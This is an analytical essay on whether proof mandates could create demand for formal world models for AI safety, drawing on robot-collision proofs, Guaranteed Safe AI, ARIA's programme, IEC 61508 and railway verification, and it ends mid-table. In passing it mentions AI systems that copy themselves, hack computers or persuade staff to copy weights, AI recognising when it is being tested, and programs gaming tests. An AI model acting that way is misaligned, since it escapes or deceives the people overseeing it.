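# Could regulators create demand for formal proof of AI safety?

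## What would a rule requiring proof ask for, and whom would it turn into a user?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers use it, usually alongside testing, for some computer chips, cryptographic software, and railway and aircraft controls. Testing shows how a system behaved in the cases someone tried, while a proof covers every case that a mathematical model of the system allows. The proof applies only to that model. Formal assurance is evidence of safety or security that rests on such a proof as well as on tests and expert judgement.

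Some AI researchers want regulators to demand formal assurance before a developer may deploy a powerful AI system. A legal, licensing or procurement rule of this kind is a proof mandate. Proving that a machine will not hurt people requires a formal world model, which is a mathematical description of the machine's surroundings, including whatever the proof assumes about them. Anyone trying to comply with a mandate would find few such models for physical settings and fewer for social ones, partly because nobody has to use them. A mandate might change that, depending on what exactly people would have to write down. A machine far simpler than a frontier AI system is enough to illustrate this.

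### A robot and a person in an aisle

A warehouse robot drives down an aisle at 2 m/s. Its controller takes up to 0.5 s to react to its sensors, and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². In the worst case, it travels 1 m while reacting and another 1 m during the second it takes to brake, so it stops in 2 m and 1.5 s. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 m in that time. The robot must therefore detect people at least 4.25 m away to have stopped by the time they meet.

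Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved the general version of this sum with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. For a robot that does not speed up while it is deciding, their condition comes down to

distance > v²/2b + V·v/b + ε(v + V)

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, ε its reaction time and V the top speed of anything that might approach it. The aisle numbers give 4.25 m. The full condition also allows for acceleration: a robot that may be gaining speed at 1 m/s² during its reaction time needs about 5.3 m.

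The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. Here the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving, the gap to any obstacle exceeds the robot's braking distance plus the distance the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The robot starts at rest, so the invariant holds at the start. The controller may then brake, stay put, or, if the distance condition holds, choose a new course. Mitsch and colleagues showed that each of these choices, followed by up to ε seconds of motion, leaves the invariant true, so it stays true however long the robot runs. They kept the speeds, braking power and reaction time as symbols, so one proof covers every value.

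They proved a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. This one, called passive safety, requires the distance between robot and obstacle to be greater than zero whenever the robot is moving. It allows a person to walk into a stationary robot, and it allows the robot to stop where an approaching person cannot avoid it. A stricter specification, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave enough room for the other party to stop as well. If the person takes half a second to notice the robot and then slows at 1.5 m/s², the detection distance rises from 4.25 m to 5.75 m. In ordinary speech both specifications mean that the robot is safe, so somebody has to choose between them.

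The passive-safety proof assumes only that people move no faster than V. Within that limit, they can turn, double back or head straight for the robot. If people run for the door at 4 m/s when a shift ends, the required distance becomes 8 m. The theorem is still true, but a robot with sensors set for 4.25 m no longer has its guarantee against anyone who runs. A runner detected at 4.25 m reaches the robot about 0.7 s later, while it is still moving at roughly 1.6 m/s. To regain the guarantee with the same sensors, the operator would have to slow the robot to about 0.83 m/s, less than half its old speed.

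Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. Their partial remedy is a runtime monitor, a set of checks that they derive from the proved model and run on the real robot. One check compares an obstacle's measured speed with V, and if the two do not fit, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. The monitor is useful, but in the aisle it would raise the alarm about the runner at 4.25 m, when the robot was due to brake anyway, and it could not restore the missing 3.75 m.

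Machine builders have long had to choose a number like V. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the international standard for how far from a hazard to place light curtains, pressure mats and similar safeguards. The trade site Motion and Mechatronics gives the formula for that distance as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where K is the speed at which a person or limb approaches and T is the time the system takes to make the hazard safe. The other two terms are allowances, including one for reaching past the sensor before it reacts. K × T is the same calculation as 1.5 m/s times 1.5 s in the aisle. ISO describes its approach speeds as time-tested. The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, covers only people aged 14 and over, and has users confirm that their application fits these assumptions. Compliance doesn't require a formal proof, but the standard does contain a small world model of people,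 with stated limits, and an inspector could compare a robot maker's V with that model.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turns the pattern in this example into a general programme. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the aisle robot, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the bounds on reaction time and walking speed, the specification is "never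 touch anyone while moving", and the verifier is KeYmaera.

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where feasible. The world model is by far the most demanding requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, it is possible to verify statements about a system's inputs and outputs but not about the effects of those outputs.

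The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, and it can account for uncertainty about the world model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% over a thousand steps.

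The verifier should worry a regulator least. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking a finished one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the program that does it, the proof checker, can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. An assessor (the regulator, laboratory or independent body that judges the evidence) could therefore accept a proof that an AI system wrote and no human has read. The assessor would still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and a proof checker cannot test whether those are any good. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British research programme on such methods, Ammann (2026) expects trust to concentrate in the specification and the assumptions as proof search scales up.

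Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for a world model on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 the developer needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They concede that engineers may not be able to write an accurate model by hand for systems that deal with human users or the world economy, and they propose generating one with machine learning. For human behaviour they also suggest replacing prediction with a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, which is what V does in the aisle. The wider the set, the less the machine may do. Mitsch and colleagues found that a robot's permitted speed can fall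 to zero when obstacles could move too fast.

The framework's own examples show how much work remains. For a household robot, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a specification that no humans be harmed, and a world model that covers the various layouts of homes and the robot's limits. For a medical adviser, the world model is a model of the human body. Both would still have to be put into a form that a proof checker could accept, which seems hard. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model this way by saying that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model merely makes explicit. That seems right, but it doesn't make the model any cheaper to build, and a developer who relies on testing can make the same kinds of assumption without paying anyone to write them down.

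### The missing user

Mathematicians who translate theorems into a form that a computer can check have ready users in other mathematicians, who build on the results and add to the same libraries. A formal model of how people move through warehouses has no such ready users, though it would be useful to every robot maker, inspector and insurer in the business once it existed. This missing-user problem arises because the first firm to build the model would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit, and because no authority requires firms to have one.

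Dalrymple and colleagues write that developers have an incentive to disregard a safety measure when it is costly. They hope that the cost of good specifications and verification methods will be spread over later systems, each of which would be cheap to verify once the groundwork exists. That gives later users a reason to adopt proof, but not the first one. Ammann comes closer to the main problem when she remarks that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". One of her examples is a regulator who accepts a vendor's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. She adds that an outsider needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. Worn brakes, for instance, would be enough to make a machine differ from the one the proof describes.

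For now, public money funds this work in place of customers. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director at the time explained a turn away from specialised AI systems and towards a broader toolkit for modelling and proof. Ammann says the change redirected £18 million, and adds a second reason for it, which is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027, and she expects its most consequential applications to come afterwards, from a growing ecosystem. A grant can pay for a first model, but it gives nobody a reason to keep the model up to date after the money runs out.

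A rule could give several parties a reason to use a world model, though they would want different things from it. Developers would need a model to prove anything, and they would have a commercial interest in what it assumes. With 4.25 m sensors, assuming a pedestrian speed V of 1.5 m/s lets the robot travel at 2 m/s, while assuming 4 m/s limits it to 0.83 m/s, so a developer who writes the model alone benefits from assuming slow pedestrians. Assessors would have reason to question such assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues count it as a benefit of their approach that developers must state their assumptions, which regulators and the public can then challenge. An assessor who faces fifty applicants with fifty values of V will probably prefer a common model, and that preference may do more to encourage shared world models than the wording of the rule.

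Tool makers, the firms that sell provers, checkers and monitors, could spread the cost of a model library over many buyers if they trusted the rule to last. Insurers would care most about how often somebody runs in the aisle, because the guarantee lapses each time and the proof doesn't establish how often that happens. The warehouse operator would also be involved, since someone has to keep people from running. These are all inferences from what each party stands to gain or lose.

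### How hard the rule pushes, and on what

Rules of this kind come in three strengths. Under a proof mandate, a developer without a proof gets no approval. A standard may instead recommend proof, in which case a developer can choose another method and defend the choice to the assessor. Or an authority may accept proof for certification credit, meaning the assessor takes it in place of some other required evidence. For example, the maker of the aisle robot might submit a proof of passive safety and skip some of its collision trials.

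Mandates, recommendations and credit produce different amounts of demand, and it is not obvious which produces the most. A mandate reaches every applicant at once, including those who want the cheapest proof that will pass. A recommendation leads developers to use proof only if justifying an alternative is more trouble. Credit works wherever a proof costs less than the tests it replaces, so in a field with expensive tests it could well create more users than a recommendation that everyone has learned to justify not following. Standards bodies also tend to set stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they must fail, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, grades products by how deeply evaluators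 have examined them, from evaluation assurance level (EAL) 1 to EAL 7.

What a rule requires developers to prove matters at least as much as how strict the rule is. Mitsch and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers used Isabelle, another theorem prover, to verify that a C program correctly implemented a collision-avoidance algorithm. The researchers gave only an informal argument on paper for how the algorithm affected the robot's motion. Their work would fully satisfy a rule that required developers to prove their software correct, so such a rule would create users for theorem provers but none for world models. To create users for world models, the rule has to specify an outcome in the world, such as a collision with a person.

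Rules requiring proof vary enormously in how hard they are to comply with. A rule is technology-forcing if it sets a requirement that existing technology cannot meet, in order to bring about technology that can. A mandate for passive safety in warehouse robots would hardly qualify, because Mitsch and colleagues published the core of the proof in 2016. A mandate to prove that a household robot causes no harm to humans would be entirely technology-forcing, since present verification methods cover only a small part of such a system and nobody has written the model of the home that the proof would need.

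## Who argues that AI developers should have to prove safety, and how is demand meant to follow?

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would require more of AI developers than they can currently deliver. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that providers must show that their systems meet stated safety criteria, and "if that's not possible, so be it" (Russell, 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). He noted that makers of aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and sandwiches must all meet such criteria before they can sell their products.

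### Red lines

In his July testimony, Russell proposed minimum requirements rather than a proof mandate, and said that any system that broke them should be taken off the market at once. He conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, and that AI had no equivalent of the standard reactor designs that nuclear regulators can require. In December he went further. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, for a Senate forum on AI risk, Russell (2023) wrote that regulators can at least require proofs that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. For open-source systems, removal would apply to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it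 down.

Russell did not define "proofs". He compared his rule with the regulation of aviation and medicines, where much of the evidence comes from tests and trials, so an assessor could accept that kind of evidence as proof. This would create no demand for formal methods. However, in his July testimony, Russell listed formal verification among the research directions that matter and noted that it overlaps very little with current AI research.

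If he did mean mathematical proof, his red lines would require very different world models. Copying and hacking happen inside computers, which engineers can describe exactly. A specification might forbid a system to write its own weights (the numbers that training produces) to any machine outside an approved list, although this would not cover a system that persuaded an employee to copy them. For classified information, a developer would need a definition of what is classified, and the people who know are not free to publish it. Defamation is harder still, because the model would have to cover what is true of every living person and what damages a reputation. A company could perhaps formalise the ban on self-copying soon, but doing so would require almost no model of the physical or social world.

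Russell expects demand to follow from the threat of exclusion. He says an important side effect of such rules is that developers would have to do more research on making AI predictable and controllable, which would bring provably safe systems closer. He thinks they will not do enough of this research unless they have to. Gardels (2026), in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes him as saying that people in the companies admit they are hardly working on control, because they have to ship the next version before a competitor does. A chief executive who held back a release until the problem was solved would lose the job. A rule that binds every company removes that penalty, but it also rewards the least expensive way of getting a product past the regulator, which may not be a formal model.

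Russell's statements differ on whether research or regulation should come first. His July testimony ends with the hope that researchers will eventually develop provably safe AI, "which can then be mandated", whereas under his December statement regulators would require proofs now and the research would follow. His recent remarks don't settle the question. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports his comparison of AI with European nuclear plants, which must keep the risk of failure below one in ten million a year. He compared this limit with estimates of extinction risk from 10% to 70% and concluded that AI was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. Those figures give a factor of one to seven million, and the comparison mixes a total risk with a yearly one, but it does suggest that he would accept a limit on probability as a safety criterion.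 In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he described a barrier across a race track that developers may cross only once they have demonstrated the necessary safety properties.

### Chips that check proofs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro would leave much less to an assessor's judgement. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its proposal on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it runs only such code. Society would agree on the safety standards, and the chips would enforce them. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI and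 the factories that make those processors.

Russell described a gentler version in his July testimony. Computers would at first check only that an authorised producer had signed the software, as many browsers already do, and would later check a proof. He suggested that software vendors could speed up the change by releasing new versions that run only on the new machines, giving buyers a commercial reason to switch.

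To prove safety, developers would have to build their systems differently. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it complies. People would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and AI would do most of the rest. Neural networks would discover the algorithms but would mostly not run in the deployed system, because their inner workings look too messy to verify. Other AI tools would translate what a network had learned into ordinary code. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" general AI is even feasible.

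Tegmark and Omohundro base their case for refusing to run unproved code on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, the two infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated somehow, and that a sufficiently capable AI may find out how. But an assessor can only see that the applicant has not found a proof, not that none exists, so the rule would also shut out some safe systems. Tegmark and Omohundro accept a high cost, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

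Tegmark and Omohundro compare AI regulation to drug regulation. A drug company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can market a drug, so the industry invests heavily in clinical trials. They argue that AI rules would create the same incentive to invest in safety research. This is probably the clearest account of the mechanism in any of these proposals, but the analogy gives their proposal less support than it needs. The industry pays for trials because the FDA accepts them. Drug companies know how to run trials, and because they test drugs on real patients, nobody has to write down a mathematical model of the human body. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design systems to refuse any design that is not provably safe for humans, which would require such a model.

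Since a chip can only check proofs, whoever wrote the standard would have to settle the specification and its assumptions beforehand. Standards committees and hardware makers might therefore be the first real users of formal world models under this plan. *Provably safe systems* lists open problems that suggest what they would need, including formal models of tampering, sensors with proven accuracy, and limits on the error when engineers approximate a physical device as a computation. Some of the easier problems, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, need little beyond a model of the computer.

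In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Evan Miyazono (2025) puts more weight on supply. He wants wider use of formal verification in cybersecurity because AI-generated code is spreading fast. The "laws" in the title are apparently formal specifications, and the developer would have to supply a proof linking the software's behaviour to them. Few specialists can write such proofs, but he expects automation to make up for the shortage soon. The summary of the talk doesn't specify who would impose the laws or receive the proofs. That may matter less in cybersecurity than elsewhere, because anyone who stands to lose from a break-in is a possible customer.

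### A limit on risk instead of a proof

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, agree with Russell that developers should carry the burden, but do not insist on proof. Regulators would set a limit for each category of risk, and developers would have to show them that their activities stay below those limits. The example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. A regulator would still have to say whether these figures applied per year or per system. Wasil and colleagues contrast their approach with the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. That framework is voluntary and sets no limits of its own.

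To show that a system is safe, developers could use evidence about its behavior, internals and training, and about their own information security, safety culture and emergency plans. Formal proof could be used alongside this evidence, but Wasil and colleagues found few examples of formal guarantees for frontier systems. They don't propose a mandate now, but suggest that if researchers discover a way of building AI that is safe by design, governments may need to require it above some level of capability.

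A numerical limit could still create demand for world models, perhaps more than Russell's red lines would. If a developer tried to show by testing alone that a risk was below 1 in 100,000, and each test represented one independent chance of disaster, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident. No such test exists for a biological attack or an economic shock. The developer would have to argue from what the system can do to what people would do with it, accounting for attackers, laboratories and defences, and that argument is a model of the world, if only an informal one. A strict assessor would want to see where each number came from, though a lenient one might accept expert estimates at every step.

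Other proposals leave the same choice of evidence open. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international dialogues between AI scientists called IDAIS, puts the onus on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross red lines, through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, by a member of the European working group on AI risk-management standards, goes further and would halt the development of more advanced models until they are interpretable, corrigible and boundable, meaning that their failures stay within guaranteed limits. He concedes that these criteria may seem unrealistic now, but adds that loose bounds can still be useful. For example, he cannot predict how fast a person runs but knows it is below 100 km/h.

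Nobody would dispute that bound, but the warehouse robot could not operate under it. At 100 km/h a person covers almost 14 m in the half second before the robot's controller reacts, so a robot that can see only 4.25 m ahead could never start moving. A bound that is useful to the operator has to be based on knowledge of how people actually move in warehouses, and someone has to pay to collect it.

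### ARIA's attempt to persuade

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme tried to create demand by demonstration. According to Ammann, its original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in business- and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers. Binding rules would presumably have come afterwards, from governments that had already seen the method work. In Tegmark and Omohundro's account, regulation comes first and brings in the investment.

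The change of course in November 2025 came well before the demonstrations were due to finish and shortly before applications closed for the next phase of the machine-learning strand. David Dalrymple, then the director, told ARIA that he probably would not have chosen any team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills by default. In May 2026, Ammann set a new aim of making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because timely international agreement seemed less likely.

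The new starting point has readier customers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Their operators already have reason to fear attacks, since connections that once used dedicated wires now cross the internet. The proof would also need only a small world model, because it could assume that an attacker may send any message, much as the robot's proof allows for a pedestrian turning in any direction. The firewall is therefore a sensible first project, but it adds little to the stock of models of people or places. Ammann wants the tools to reach energy, transport, medical devices and epidemiology later, and part of the programme is developing a common mathematical language for such models.

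Dalrymple also expected AI companies to want the tools, because they need difficult tasks for training new systems. A program can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them, but this is much harder when it must come with a proof that covers every case. This demand would not depend on a regulator. However, a company training a model needs many problems with checkable answers, and it matters little to the company whether the warehouse in a problem resembles a real one.

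Some of the hope from 2024 remains, as Ammann thinks that working systems with guarantees could slowly change what standards bodies and governments believe is achievable. Her remark that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it concerns this part of the plan. She wants organisations to be able to pass verified work to one another with its guarantees intact and, where necessary, without revealing confidential details. As a funding agency, ARIA can support research on this but cannot make a regulator accept the result.

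The revision is only weak evidence against persuasion as a way to create demand, because Ammann's judgement concerns international agreement within a useful time. A single national regulator or procurement office might be easier to convince. The US government may even have some interest in requiring approval before release. *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* (Gilman, 2026) reports Russell's claim that the White House had quietly begun talking to the major AI companies about a regime resembling the FDA. That report is second-hand, and such a regime could rely entirely on tests rather than formal proof.

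### Letting practice lead

Some opponents of strict rules think the danger is exaggerated. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from the technology think tank ITIF, went to the same forum as Russell's December statement and calls claims that AI developers are "playing God" misleading. Fortune (2023) quoted Google as saying that AI needs regulation that is "proportionately tailored" to its risks and still allows innovation. A better argument against requiring proof is that rules about evidence should follow practice, even if the risks are grave.

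Regulators can use only evidence that someone knows how to produce and someone else knows how to judge. Evaluators can already test AI systems, and they may find failures that nobody would have thought to put in a specification. Auditors can check whether a company protects its weights from theft and whether its staff report problems, neither of which a proof about the software would show. Liability makes developers pay for harms that regulators didn't foresee, and lets them choose the precautions that work best. If proof turns out to be one of those precautions, companies and their insurers will adopt it, and regulators can then require what the better companies already do. Discussing AI systems that already affect life and property, the security researcher Bruce Schneier sees no technical way to verify their integrity at present (*Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, 2026). If he is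 right, a general requirement for proof would today amount to a ban, and legislators who want a ban should openly vote for one.

Russell would answer that a developer who cannot show that a system is safe should not deploy it. That disagreement is about how much risk people should bear while verification methods mature, so no finding about the methods will settle it. The alternatives also have weaknesses. Wasil and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during testing less reassuring. Liability deters least where the harm is greatest, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

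The argument for waiting also depends on practice developing without prompting from regulators. That may well happen for software proofs, as AI makes them cheaper and attacks make them more valuable. It seems less likely for models of physical and social settings, because of the missing-user problem. Liability might lead to a few such models. After an accident in the aisle, a court could ask what walking speed the robot's maker had assumed and why, and a maker that had written down its model would at least be able to answer.

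## What does IEC 61508 ask for at its highest safety level, and who actually demands proof?

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has recommended formal methods for the most critical software since the late 1990s. These methods include formal specification as well as proof. Engineers in many industries work to the standard, so their record gives a rough idea of how much proof a recommendation produces without a mandate.

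### From an accident to a failure rate

The standard applies to safety functions, which are jobs a system does to prevent a particular harm, such as stopping a train before it reaches occupied track. Engineers estimate how severe the accident would be and how often it would happen without the function. They then decide how often they could tolerate it, and the size of the gap between the two frequencies determines the SIL. For a function that works continuously, each SIL sets a limit on the rate of dangerous failures. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) gives the limit for SIL 4 as 10⁻⁸ per hour, an average of one failure in 11,400 years of operation.

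Sabatier and Burdy (2013), who work for ClearSy, a French company that carries out proofs for railways, describe choosing the tolerable rate as a human judgement that depends on how many people might die, not a matter of proof. In *System level formal verification*, they use a stricter limit for head-on train collisions, 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in 114,000 years.

Testing cannot confirm numbers this small. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of completing it. That gives

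T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Demonstrating SIL 4 through operation alone would take about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or 34,000 years. A thousand identical systems running in parallel would need 34 years, provided that none failed and nobody changed the software.

| SIL | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | Formal methods for software |
|---|---|---|---|
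| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | no recommendation |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | recommended |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | recommended |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | highly recommended |

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA turned this calculation into a general argument. They concluded that no feasible amount of testing could quantify the reliability of life-critical software. Running several separately written versions did not solve the problem, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit the same year and applied it to other kinds of evidence too, including proof, since an assessor still has to allow for a mistake in the proof or the specification.

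A rough calculation shows how much that allowance matters. Suppose a system has run for 3.4 years without a dangerous failure, which supports a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The supplier also has a proof, and the assessor sees a 1% chance that it misses something because the specification, an assumption or a tool is wrong. If the system can fail dangerously only in that case, and then at no more than 10⁻⁴ per hour, the expected rate is at most 10⁻⁶. That bound is a hundred times lower than the operating record alone supports, but still a hundred times too high for SIL 4. To reach 10⁻⁸, the assessor would have to put the chance of a flaw at one in ten thousand, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that.

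The standard avoids this problem by not requiring a measured failure rate for software. Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random. A software bug causes a systematic failure, which occurs every time its triggering conditions arise. Sabatier and Burdy explain that the standards treat probability calculations as irrelevant to such failures and instead prescribe development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. In practice, software qualifies for SIL 4 if its developers used methods considered good enough for that level.

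### Highly recommended

A company can reach SIL 4 without a formal proof, because even a "highly recommended" technique is optional if the assessor accepts the developer's reasons for omitting it. The tables also offer substitutes. For software safety requirements, for example, they list formal methods in the same entry as semi-formal ones such as state-transition diagrams, and the developer normally needs only one of the two.

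Jones and Thomas write that "major European companies" repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory for SIL 4 software in successive revisions of IEC 61508. They don't name the companies or report their reasons. Both believe that formal methods are essential for high-quality software, and Thomas co-founded Praxis, a British firm that sold such work, so they are not neutral. Their account is good evidence that the attempts failed, but little evidence of why.

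Thomas did hear one objection first-hand, at a meeting of NATS, the British air traffic control company. NATS was considering a new system, iFACTS, that developers would write in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. Somebody objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always demand evidence that strong in future. NATS went ahead anyway. The objector was worried about setting a precedent, and probably not about quality, since NATS already had a system from Praxis that failed so rarely that Praxis had to retrain NATS staff in how to restart it. A company with the same worry may not mention a proof it could easily supply, and it has a reason to oppose a mandate.

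Lecomte (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, reviews 25 years of industrial projects and lists more ordinary reasons he often hears for not using formal methods, including a lack of understanding, staff without the right education, difficulty in fitting the methods into existing development, and "no explicit requirement from the market". The last reason is circular if companies also vote against such a requirement.

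ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, in *Formal Methods in Industry*, report a survey of 130 formal-methods experts, 71.5% of whom blamed engineers' lack of training for slow adoption. About two-thirds pointed to academic tools that nobody maintains professionally. On cost, 58.5% thought that formal methods pay off in the medium and long term, but only 15% thought that they pay off immediately. These are the views of people who like the methods, and even they mostly expect a wait. A manager who has to deliver a product this year could accept every one of these figures and still vote against a mandate.

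The companies' position also has a reasonable argument behind it, whether or not they made it. A rule that only requires formal methods leaves open what the developer must prove. Jones and Thomas mention numerous machine-checked proofs that failed to capture what their users wanted to establish. The UK Ministry of Defence nevertheless required formal specification and verification in its own procurement standard, Def Stan 00-55, in 1991.

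### Paris buys a method

Formal proof became established in railways largely because some customers wanted it. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software (since replaced by EN 50716), highly recommended formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, as ter Beek and colleagues note. Other industries have similar recommendations, but formal proof is not common everywhere engineers build SIL 4 systems, so a recommendation alone is not enough.

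They chose B, a method devised by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. A developer using B starts with an abstract description of what the software must do, then adds detail in steps called refinements. The first description might specify only that the doors open when the train is standing at a platform. A later one would specify how the software works out that the train has stopped. At each step, a tool generates statements that the developer must prove to show that the more detailed version never does anything the previous version forbids. The last version is close enough to ordinary code for a program to translate it.

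*Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) traces the use of B in rail to difficulties with SACEM, a driving-assistance system on line A of the RER, the Paris region's express railway. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, then joined the national railway SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS in investing heavily to turn B into an industrial method. The buyers therefore paid for some of the tool development, instead of writing a requirement and waiting for suppliers to meet it.

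The first large result was the safety software for metro line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998. According to Abrial, the software had 115,000 lines of B, which the developers translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. It required about 27,800 proofs. The prover found roughly 92% automatically, and people guided it through the rest in about seven person-months.

ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert as saying in 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time", and adds that it has remained reliable for over 25 years. ClearSy has a commercial interest in advertising this because it supplies Atelier B, the main tool for the B method, but Hennebert was speaking for the customer. RATP also went on to use B on other Paris lines, which supports his assessment.

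Suppliers took the B method abroad. On New York's Canarsie line, for example, developers used it to produce Ada code for equipment on the trains and beside the track (Mentre 2014, *Scalability of Formal Methods*). The proofs in these software projects, like the Isabelle proof of a collision-avoidance program, connect a specification to code and don't require a model of how fast a train can actually stop.

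### The Flushing line on paper

New York City Transit went further on the Flushing line, line 7 of the subway. ClearSy's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc of New York's line 7* names New York City Transit as the client for a proof about the whole system, trains and track included. The operator had ordered a new control system from Thales to let trains run closer together than the old signals and track equipment allowed. Computers on the trains work out their positions and report them by radio, and computers beside the track tell each train how far it may go.

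Sabatier and Burdy introduce their approach with a much smaller problem, a signal that protects a switch. A controller may want to turn the signal red and move the switch while a train is approaching, which could derail it. To prevent this, railways keep the switch locked for a time T after the signal turns red if a train is already close. The proof assumes that once a driver can see a red signal, the train stops within a known distance and in less than T, including reaction time. A train too far away to see the signal change will therefore stop before reaching it. A closer train will stop while the switch is still locked. If it has passed the signal by then, a track circuit, which detects trains electrically through the rails, reports it and the switch stays locked.

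The reasoning is simple, but the equipment may not be exactly where the proof assumes it is. The track circuit may begin slightly beyond the signal, and a driver may lose sight of the signal slightly before reaching it. If a train stops with its front between those points, it has not triggered the circuit, and the driver, who can no longer see the red light, may drive on after the switch has unlocked. Engineers can fix this by starting the circuit very close to the signal, once someone has stated the assumption precisely enough to notice the problem.

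The theorem for the whole line is that, at every moment, each train can be assigned a protection zone, a stretch of track that overlaps with no other train's zone and contains only locked switches and no other obstacle. Each train must also be able to stay inside its zone using its own brakes. Without the braking condition, a train that stayed inside its zone by running into the one ahead would satisfy the theorem. The proof works by induction, like the one for the aisle robot, and shows that every permitted change to the zones, such as extending one forwards or freeing the track behind a train, keeps them separate. A second theorem rules out excessive speed.

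To prove all this, ClearSy had to describe the railway. The description included assumptions like these:

| Part of the railway | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
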